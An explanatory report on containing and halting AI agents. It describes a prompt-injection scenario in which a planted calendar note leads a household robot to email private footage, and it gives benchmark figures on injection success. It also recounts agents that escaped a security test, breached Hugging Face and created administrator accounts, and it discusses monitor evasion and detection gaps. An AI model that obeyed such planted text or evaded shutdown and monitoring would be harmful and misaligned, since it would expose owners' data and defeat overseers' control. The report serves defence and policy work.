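This kind of leak needs private data that the agent can read, text from someone untrusted, and a way to send data out. The household robot has all three. Suppose a stranger sends a calendar invitation for a boiler inspection and adds a note telling the agent to email last week's hallway footage to an "insurance" address. When the owner asks what is happening tomorrow, the agent reads the invitation, tells the owner about the inspection, and sends the footage, which shows the stranger when the house is usually empty.

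Removing any one of the three blocks the leak, but each has a cost.

| What the household removes | How | What the robot can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent that reads invitations cannot open footage | Check the footage to see whether the plumber in the calendar came |
| Untrusted text | The agent sees only the times of events that strangers create | Follow a note such as "please use the side door" |
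| A way out | The agent can send messages only to the family's phones | Send the plumber a picture of the leaking pipe |

An agent's ability to send data out is the hardest kind of access to block completely. An agent can send data out in the address of a web page it loads, and accepting an invitation sends a reply to whoever wrote it. The list of permitted recipients also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

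The household doesn't have to give up any of the three permanently. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's policies can forbid an agent from holding two permissions in the same session, such as reading sensitive data and sending external messages. The robot could then review footage in one session and write to the plumber in another. But if the agent saves what it saw in a memory that the next session reads, the data can still leak. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave this kind of memory to future work.

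Even with the leak blocked, an attacker could plant text in the invitation that makes the robot unlock the back door. Preventing that requires a limit on the door command itself.

### Giving the agent less data

A message to a permitted recipient can still disclose too much personal data. In one test in *NOMOS* (2026), an attack got an agent to email a user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy did not forbid this. Giving the agent only the personal data its task needs, known as data minimisation, reduces what such a message can reveal.

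Field-level access lets an agent read some parts of a record but not others. If the owner asks the robot to vacuum when nobody is in a meeting, the calendar service can supply start and end times without titles, guests or notes. This protects private data and also keeps the agent from reading any instructions planted in the titles or notes. The service should also limit whose records the agent sees. The six agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking.

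Redaction removes or masks sensitive details, for example by blurring faces while leaving a parcel visible. Separate software has to do this before the footage reaches the agent's model, because the agent can leak whatever it has received. Automatic redaction is also unreliable over many images. If the software misses a face in 1% of frames and the misses are independent, a ten-second clip at 15 frames a second has a 78% chance of showing the face at least once. A person who leaves the same house at eight every morning is also easy to identify, even if their whole body is blurred.

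A read-only copy prevents the agent from deleting or altering the original, and it can be much smaller. If the robot stores 30 days of footage at four hours a day, a copy of the ten minutes around the delivery contains 1/720 of the 120 hours stored. The agent can still leak those ten minutes, and someone has to delete the copy afterwards.

Separate agents keep untrusted text away from private data. The May 2026 guidance suggests distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the household, a reading agent could open invitations without access to footage or messages. It would pass on only a date, a time and one of a few fixed labels, such as "repair" or "delivery", and ordinary software would reject anything else. If the agent could write a free-form summary, it could pass on the planted instruction too. A manipulated reading agent can still report the wrong time, so the owner might miss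 the plumber, but it cannot expose the footage.

Logs need the same care, because a log that includes every prompt and image is another copy of the personal data. OpenAI advises logging references and decisions, with as little of the content as possible. The robot's log would therefore record that the agent opened the hallway footage at 10:05, but would not include the footage itself.

### What the limits stop, and what they cost

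An unprotected agent's vulnerability to planted text depends on the model and the attack. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully crafted attacks on four models succeeded 79% of the time on average when the agent planned ahead and 91% when it decided step by step. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models each resisted a standard attack in all 20 cases tried.

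Several research groups have tested least privilege on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks and encounters text planted to divert it. Progent, built by Shi and colleagues, has an LLM write a list of permitted tools and details for each task, and ordinary software enforces the list. When the agent learns something new, the LLM can propose a change to the list. The software applies the change if it narrows the agent's permissions and asks for approval if it widens them. Only 6% of changes needed approval.

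Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many of its tasks as before. To imitate a careless user, they approved every request for wider permissions. This makes the result more convincing, because Anthropic's testers rarely rejected a dangerous command. When a person reviewed the rules properly, no attack succeeded.

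Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested their gateway on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The gateway's rules also check where important details come from. For example, they do not let a payment go through if the recipient appears only in untrusted text.

| Model and benchmark | Successful attacks, before and after | User's tasks completed under attack, before and after | Loss of completed tasks without an attack |
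|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. None of the 949 attacks in the AgentDojo tests with GPT-5.4 succeeded, but that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, even if the attacks were independent. An attacker who knew the rules might also do better than these prepared attacks.

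Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent and found a larger loss of usefulness than its developers had reported. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 68% of tasks with Progent, compared with 78% with their own gateway. They have an interest in their gateway doing well, and they wrote its rules by hand from the benchmark's tools and task descriptions. Few households could write such rules for everything they might ask a robot to do.

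Least privilege does little against attacks that resemble the user's task. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), 18 of 609 attacks still succeeded, and in 14 of them the attacker wanted the same kind of action that the user had asked for. For example, if a robot may send its owner's sister one clip, a rule that permits "send a clip to the sister" also lets it send the wrong clip, so the token has to name the specific clip.

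Under stricter rules, an agent can complete far fewer tasks. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent with a simple filter on its tools completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. It completed 62.5% under rules that tracked where its data came from, and 33.2% under rules that controlled where data could flow. In the *aiAuthZ* test, a strict list of permitted payees reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The household robot would have the same problem if its owner asked it to send a picture to the address in the plumber's invitation. The request would be genuine, but a strict rule would block it because the address comes only from untrusted text.

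An attacker might also use the limits to disable the owner's agent. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system starts each agent with a trust score of 0.8 and cuts it by 30% after every refused request. After three refusals the score is 0.27, below the threshold of 0.3, and the system cancels all of the agent's permissions. A stranger who can't get the footage could perhaps cause this by planting three notes that each lead the robot's agent to make a request the system refuses.

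OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work push people towards less controlled tools. A rough calculation shows how this could happen at home. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains a planted attack, and the limits perform as they did for GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo. Without the limits, 33.2% of attacks succeed, so a leak happens about once in 30,000 tasks, or once every four years for a robot that does 20 tasks a day. With them, no attack succeeds, but an extra 7.2% of tasks fail, or about 1.4 a day. That is roughly 2,200 extra failed tasks for each leak prevented, and the owner may well switch the limits off long before they prevent one.

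It would be better to apply the strict rules only to tasks that open the footage or the calendar. If that is one task in ten, and the rules raise the failure rate of those tasks by the same amount, the owner sees about one additional failure a week. The protection against leaks stays the same as long as the other tasks cannot access private data.

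## Halting a software agent that is already running

Access limits reduce the harm an agent can do, but somebody may still have to stop one mid-task. Suppose the aluminium frame factory has an agent that buys metal, pays suppliers and sends production orders to the line. The production planner sees it paying the wrong supplier and closes its window. On many systems the window only displays what the agent is doing, and the program keeps running on a server. Even ending that program can leave other things running.

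| What carries on | Why | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Helper agents | Each runs as a separate process, often with its own credentials | Ending every process the agent started |
| Scheduled jobs | A timer starts the agent again, for example every hour | Switching off the timer |
| Queued instructions | They are already in another system, such as the bank's | Cancelling them in that system |
| Copies on other servers | Cloud software may replace any copy that stops | Switching off automatic replacement, then ending each copy |

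Suppose the agent has scheduled a payment of £40,000 for 5 p.m., and the planner shuts the agent down completely at 4.40. The bank already has the instruction and will still pay at five, so the planner has 20 minutes to cancel the payment with the bank. Likewise, the line's scheduling system holds a production order for 200 frames, and the cells keep making them without the agent.

Staff can easily miss a copy of an agent when shutting it down. In July 2026, OpenAI had to shut down a family of research models. Its staff reported by 23 July that everything using those models had stopped, but they later found another version, which was little used, and shut it down on 29 July. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An owner should keep a list of each agent's copies, timers and accounts, and regularly compare it with what is running.

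### A halt sequence

The order of the steps matters because an agent that still works can undo them or find a way around them. For the purchasing agent, the factory's staff could proceed like this:

1. **Block new tasks.** Switch off timers, incoming requests, automatic replacement and the agent's ability to start helpers. Otherwise new copies may appear as fast as staff end the old ones.
2. **Cut the link to the AI model.** The agent and all helpers that use the model can then choose no further actions. Some programs switch to a backup model when the first one does not answer, so staff have to block that link too.
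3. **Cut network access.** A script that the agent has already written needs no model and could go on sending payments. Staff need a separate connection that stays open, or they will lock themselves out.
4. **Revoke credentials.** A copy on a server that the network block missed can still log in. Revocation comes after the network block because staff have to do it service by service, and some tokens work until they expire.
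5. **End processes.** By now, a process that staff overlook has no model, network or valid login. If they had ended the processes first, a surviving helper would still have had all three.
6. **Cancel queued actions.** A person does this from their own account, in the systems that hold the instructions. The agent can no longer put them back.
7. **Preserve logs.** Copy them to a computer that the agent could never reach.
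8. **Check what was already done.** Compare the logs with the records of the bank, the suppliers and the production line.

Some steps may have to start before the agent is cut off. If a payment is due in five minutes, a second person should cancel it while the first cuts the agent off. Ending a process erases anything it held only in memory. If the logs exist only on the agent's computer, staff should freeze the processes and copy their memory before ending them.

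The last check also prevents double payments. If the halt comes after the bank accepts a payment but before the agent records it, the agent's records will show the bill as unpaid. An agent restarted from those records would pay it again. Money already sent to the wrong supplier is harder to deal with, because the factory has to ask the bank or the supplier to return it.

Some products combine several of these steps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but blocking credentials cannot recall a payment the bank has accepted.

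### When the agent is directing a machine

If anyone is in danger, staff should use the emergency stop before doing anything else. Otherwise, they should first take control of the machine away from the agent and either bring the machine to its safe state or hand it to a conventional controller. They should then cancel queued machine orders as the second step, instead of the sixth.

In the software sequence, staff can deal with the queue later because most instructions do nothing until they are due. A production line, however, works through its queue continuously. If it makes a frame every 20 seconds and staff take ten minutes to reach the queue, it will make another 30 frames from the wrong order.

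Cutting the network first could also make the machine less safe. A pump might keep following its last command, and a robot might stop in a doorway when it loses contact. Staff should leave the machine's own credentials valid until it has finished its approved exit, because its local controller may need them to put down a load. Once the machine is safe, staff can halt the agent in the usual order.

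### The UK's interim advice of August 2026

The UK's NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported. A government-backed assessment in July had found 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which agents took actions involving real people or organizations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

The NCSC tells organizations that they "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" on an agent. According to Turner, it warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough. Organizations may also need controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model (the second and third steps above). The NCSC also recommends naming the people responsible for an agent and monitoring it in near real time. It suggests running experiments during office hours at first, and allowing night and weekend work only after the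 controls have proved effective.

Outsiders may notice a runaway agent before its owner does. The NCSC therefore encourages owners to make their agents' activity easy to trace, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. Someone who notices an agent misbehaving might then phone its owner within minutes.

The way staff cut off a running agent depends on its network access. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists the NCSC's four levels: unrestricted access, access to an approved list of destinations, access only to the model's service, and no outside access. At the third level, a single network block also cuts the agent's link to the model. At the fourth, the model runs inside the sandbox, so staff have to stop the model itself.

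The NCSC says that formal guidance will replace this advice. Its further advice of 24 November covers defence against attackers' agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reports that the British government has also promised to work out, with help from the NCSC and the AI Security Institute, how to contain incidents involving agents.

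### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems, replaced some of the stolen credentials and disclosed the incident on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its own network, and its staff began stopping the security test its agents were running in. On 20 July, nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems, the two companies' records showed that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

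OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new shutdown procedure that still depends on people. Automated monitors read the agents' written reasoning and check their actions. The most severe alerts page researchers and security engineers at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something. If both periods run in full, the agents can continue for an hour. An agent that sent a payment every ten seconds would send 360 in that time.

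OpenAI is developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. This would work like a watchdog timer, with a person's answer as the expected signal. It is also developing tools to halt all work of one type across the company, so staff do not have to find each run separately.

OpenAI's end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In September, it told two members of the US Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The company has not shown that such a shutdown works.

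OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved its monitors with knowledge of this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well they would detect a different one. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

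### Automatic and human triggers

People can be slow to stop an agent even when they get a warning in time. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual network activity. They traced it to a security test and advised that the test could continue. Under the 30-minute rule, even after finding the source, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false.

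An automatic trigger reacts faster, but it can stop only what it detects. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitoring never detected 20 of them and detected 8 every time. Running the same monitor repeatedly could therefore help with at most the other 12. These attacks were specially designed, so the detection rate for ordinary mistakes may be quite different.

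Automatic triggers also raise false alarms. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. If a monitor detects 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it raises about five false alarms a day and one real alarm every eleven days, or about 56 false alarms for each real one. At that rate, an automatic halt is worthwhile only if ignoring a real alarm does at least 56 times as much harm as a needless halt.

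In most offices, briefly pausing one agent easily passes that test, but revoking every credential in the company probably doesn't. The monitor could therefore act on its own to cut the suspicious agent's link to the model and freeze the agent's scripts, then page someone to decide within a set time whether to complete the rest of the sequence. If nobody answers, the halt should continue automatically.

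The NCSC's Dave Chismon takes a similar view of automated cyber defence. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC has a framework for finding the lowest-risk actions to automate first. Chismon warns that researchers still need better ways to prove that these actions are low risk. Pausing an agent may be low risk in a purchasing office but not at a pumping station.

Either a person or the monitor should be able to halt the agent, and a person should be able to do so even when the monitor classifies the agent as harmless. Only a person should be able to restart it.

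### Timing a drill

In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% said their organizations lacked a tested way to shut down a running agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks had expected 60%.

A useful drill includes everything that might keep running after the agent is told to stop. The factory could start a harmless test agent with two helpers, an hourly timer, a copy on a second server and a queued payment of one penny to the factory's own account. The stopping time runs from the alarm to the last action that any system records, which may come well after the console displays "stopped".

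Suppose the person on call answers at minute 4 and decides at minute 10 to halt the agent. The link to the model is cut at minute 11 and the network at minute 13, when the console displays "stopped". But a script on the second server, which everyone forgot, keeps sending requests until minute 25. The time to halt is therefore 25 minutes, including 6 for the decision and 12 for the forgotten server. A clear rule for deciding and an up-to-date list of servers would save much more time here than a faster switch.

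The team should repeat the drill at night, without warning, and after any change to the agent. After ten successful drills in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A drill should also test whether the business can work without the agent. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that a shutdown triggered too readily could cause economic harm, because so many processes depend on AI models.

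### Models on hardware that no provider controls

When an agent uses a model in a provider's data centre, the provider can cut off the agent's access to the model. Bills in the US Congress would require some developers to be able to do this. But anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot cut off access.

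If the factory runs such a model itself, its staff can stop the model's process or switch off the server, but they first have to know where it is running. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

If an intruder runs the agent on a computer elsewhere, the factory can't shut it down. The factory can only block the agent's connections, revoke any credentials the agent has stolen and ask the bank to freeze payments. The intruder can keep the agent running and try again with another password.

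The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more direct control in 2024, under which AI chips would need a valid licence to operate. Whoever issued the licences could then stop an agent by letting its chips' licences lapse. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge AI chip had the mechanism. Agents could keep running on chips already in use that lack it.

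## Who must provide a stop and who may use it

Unless a stop is automatic, a person has to decide to use it. The law can require manufacturers to fit stops, and it can also set conditions for restarting and give people the authority to use stops. But people might not use a stop even when it is clearly marked and anyone is allowed to press it.

### A button that nobody pressed

A man died after he fell on an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. He fell shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026. About a dozen people walked past before a passer-by called the emergency services roughly 18 minutes after he fell, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Perez adds that two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. A marked stop button was beside them, but the escalator kept running until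 a transit employee stopped it at 5.21.

A stop works only if somebody sees the danger, knows where the control is and feels allowed to use it. The two people who pulled at the man saw that he was in trouble, but they may not have noticed the button, or they may have thought that only staff could press it.

On 31 July, a woman's clothing caught in the same escalator. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that this time the person ahead of her pressed the button, and she escaped with a hand injury. After the first accident, the transit authority had started a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. In June, the City of Cambridge had also advised riders to look for the buttons as they approach an escalator (*Escalator Safety*, 2026). One rescue can't prove that the campaign worked, because the second victim may have had a more alert rider in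 front of her.

Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing the emergency stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Having someone on duty also helps. When a person with a pushcart fell on a Washington escalator, the station manager shut it down about 57 seconds later, according to WMSC's *2026.06.05 Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026).

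Danger is harder to recognize in an industrial plant. In 2014, a chemical release killed four workers at a DuPont plant in Texas. Alarms had sounded in the control room, but the operators blamed the high pressure on a familiar problem with water in the pipes.

At home, the only person present may be unable to use the stop. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets an internet-connected oven overheat while a child is alone with it. The child has no account, and the oven has no button that works without one.

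Even trained people with a clear duty to stop often carry on. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. A factory can reduce hesitation by having every new worker press a stop button in a drill and by promising not to punish honest false alarms. London's railway byelaws similarly penalize only people who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause".

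The person who uses a stop also needs to know that it has worked. In 2013, smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. An app that stops a robot should therefore show that the command has arrived and that the robot is stopping.

### What 1,400 AI incidents show

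At Davis station, a stop existed and nobody used it. In most recorded AI incidents, nobody had an adequate way to stop the system, according to *The Law of Stop*. Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and used 80 of them to develop his questions. Two AI models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then answered the questions separately for the other 1,400:

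1. Was the AI central to the harm? This question removed 187 incidents and left 1,213.
2. What stopped the system? The possible answers were a technical cutoff, a private decision such as withdrawing a product, a cutoff by a platform or cloud provider, a court order, a government order, or nothing.
3. Could a stop have worked? If it could but none existed, was the missing element technical or legal?

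Nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% (about 970) of the 1,213 incidents. The most common reason was that nobody had the technology or the legal authority to stop it. Less often, someone failed to use an available stop, or no stop was possible even in principle.

With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and other systems that act physically or autonomously, the technical means to stop them was mostly missing, so a new legal power would do little unless somebody also built the stop.

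This contrast relies on the least certain part of the coding. The two models agreed in only 60% of cases on whether a stop could have worked and what was missing. Perez's agreement score implies that they would have agreed in about 41% by chance. They agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, compared with about 63% by chance. Perez resolved disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance, after looking at a preview of 200 incidents.

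Agreement between the models doesn't prove that they were right, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The database also depends on public reports, and people are less likely to report an event if someone stopped the robot before it hurt anyone. The 80% figure therefore probably overstates how often malfunctioning AI systems keep running.

### Authority to stop and authority to restart

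Older industries let more people stop machines that are safe to stop. Anyone may stop an escalator in an emergency. Stopping a refinery can be dangerous, so fewer people have the authority to do it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one.

An AI-controlled plant can let more people use a stop if the stop leads to a safe state by itself. Suppose a button at a water pumping station switches control of the pump from the AI to a conventional controller. A cleaner can safely press that button without knowing how full the tank is. If the button cuts the pump's power instead, a trained operator should decide whether to press it.

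Regulators can also stop a plant, but their powers vary. In the United States, a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the site, and the labor secretary has to ask a court to act. The environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court first is impracticable. European governments must prohibit a site with major chemical hazards from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. These powers apply whether or not an AI system runs the plant.

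Someone must also keep a stopped machine safe. In July 2013, a fire broke out on an oil train parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut down the locomotive, as the railway's instructions directed. With the locomotive off, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the hand brakes alone could not hold the train. It rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people.

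In aviation, too, a restart needs stronger evidence than a stop. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, once it had specified the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again.

Restarting a machine and giving control back to its AI agent are separate decisions. Suppose an agent sends robots into a closed aisle where a repair crew is working, and someone stops the robots. Once the crew has left, a worker who has checked the aisle can restart the robots under manual control. The agent should get control back only after an engineer has found out why it ignored the closure, corrected the fault and repeated the situation in a simulator.

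### What European law requires

In the European Union, a machine's manufacturer has to provide the emergency stop. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires at least one emergency stop device on most machines. The stop must work in every operating mode. Releasing the device may allow a restart but must not itself restart the machine, as under ISO 13850.

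The regulation also has rules for control systems, including those that learn or act autonomously:

- The control system must withstand foreseeable malicious attacks that could make the machine dangerous.
- A machine that learns must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the operator nor the machine may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
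- People must be able to correct a learning machine at any time to keep it safe.

If a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", an independent body has to assess it.

Under the regulation, the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine, such as the robot that fetches bins, may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the working area, either directly or by means such as cameras. A warehouse still needs the fixed reset buttons near the machine for use after an emergency stop.

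A factory that modifies a machine can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the original manufacturer had not planned for the change and the change creates a hazard or increases a risk that requires new protective measures. Connecting an AI planner to an old robot cell might be such a change. But these rules are about machinery, so they don't require a factory to be able to end an agent's processes or revoke its credentials.

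Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. High-risk systems include AI safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The provider must build in the stop. The organization that uses the system must arrange the oversight, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may restart.

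These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as utilities, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Rules in Korea, China and Montana

Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, including international agreements and companies' own policies. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. Perez counted a national law and a company policy as one instrument each, so the figures don't show what share of AI systems must have a stop.

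| Rule | What it requires | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | An emergency shutdown of an AI-based service when a government agency requests it | A shutdown before an agency asks |
| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it | Physical danger from machines |
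| Montana's act on AI-controlled critical infrastructure (2025) | An operator must write a risk management policy that considers recognized standards | A public power to order the AI to stop |

Of these three, Montana's act is the most relevant to machines. One of the standards it names, from the US standards institute NIST, recommends having a way to deactivate an AI system that performs badly and making someone responsible for using it. An operator in Montana must consider that advice but may not have to follow it. Perez finds that American state laws on AI impose duties such as reporting and assessment but give nobody the power to halt a running system.

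### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US federal government has no general legal power to stop an AI system, so in June 2026 it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, without disclosing a specific national-security finding. Anthropic argued that the weakness that prompted the order was narrow and already known. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe AI, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Access returned in stages after the company trained a classifier to block the known way around its safeguards.

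A bill in Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create such a process for the largest AI developers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill covers AI systems that were developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, are offered to others and earned their developer at least $500 million in the previous year. The developer would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off individual users and shut the model down.

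An emergency order would work like this:

1. The homeland security secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, which may include a complete shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model and its records, notifies users where practicable and confirms that it has complied.
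4. Federal officials verify this, for example through an audit or inspection.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary has five days to respond. It can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

The order stays in force while the secretary reconsiders it. If the company takes the full 48 hours and the secretary takes the full five days, the company waits a week for that decision.

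Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the government would rely on the company to obey a shutdown order, because it would have no button of its own or direct access to the company's servers. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and the attorney general could take it to court. If a model earns more than $7.3 billion a year, its daily revenue exceeds the maximum fine, so the fine alone might not enforce a long shutdown.

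Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitoring system and loss of control. Unintended behaviour also counts if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. An incident in which a robot killed one worker would not meet the death threshold, but it might still count as a loss of control if the model had ignored its operator's instructions.

The bill excludes incidents in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that have escaped a test are still part of it. The bill also sets no conditions for restarting a model after a shutdown.

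### Other proposals and their prospects

As of 26 November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take office in January. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

Two other proposals appeared in November. California's recommendations of 18 November include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and a requirement that AI developers have verified plans for containing risks. The governor-elect has said he will work on them with the legislature from January. On 19 November, three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Neither proposal was law when Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reviewed them on 23 November.

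The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But President Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). To override a veto with every member voting, the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest in AI legislation in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

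### Arguments about a public power to stop AI

Supporters see a shutdown capability as a basic condition for releasing a powerful model. In Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says that no advanced model should operate without "a reliable off switch". Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI told Newsweek that 81% of voters in his group's own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. That shows interest in the subject, but not support for this bill. The June order is a better argument for legislation because the government has already stopped AI models without a law designed for the purpose. The bill would at least set out grounds, a procedure and a right of appeal.

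Critics worry about who would use the power to order a shutdown. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. The bill requires the secretary to report each order to Congress, but reporting an order doesn't suspend it.

Bureau of AI, a publication on risk management, objects that neither California's recommendations nor the outline of the SAFE AI Act defines the evidence needed for an emergency shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act is more specific, but an official would still have to judge whether a model had hidden an "intention" or pursued an unintended goal.

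A stop that is too broad can also do lasting harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the government had treated every rig as equally dangerous, but the government replaced it with a similar one. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An order against an AI model could affect far more businesses. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about companies that depend on such a model.

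Perez argues that a single switch cannot govern a system whose parts belong to several firms. He proposes a duty to maintain a stop at each place where someone can halt an agent, and emergency powers over the computing infrastructure the agent uses. He also proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators access to the evidence, and calls for backup systems that do not depend on AI.

A factory or utility would need such a backup if the AI Kill Switch Act became law. The homeland security department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and could require developers to move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But developers would have to notify users only "to the extent practicable". If a developer shut its model down within minutes, a water company might learn of the order only after its pump scheduler had stopped responding.
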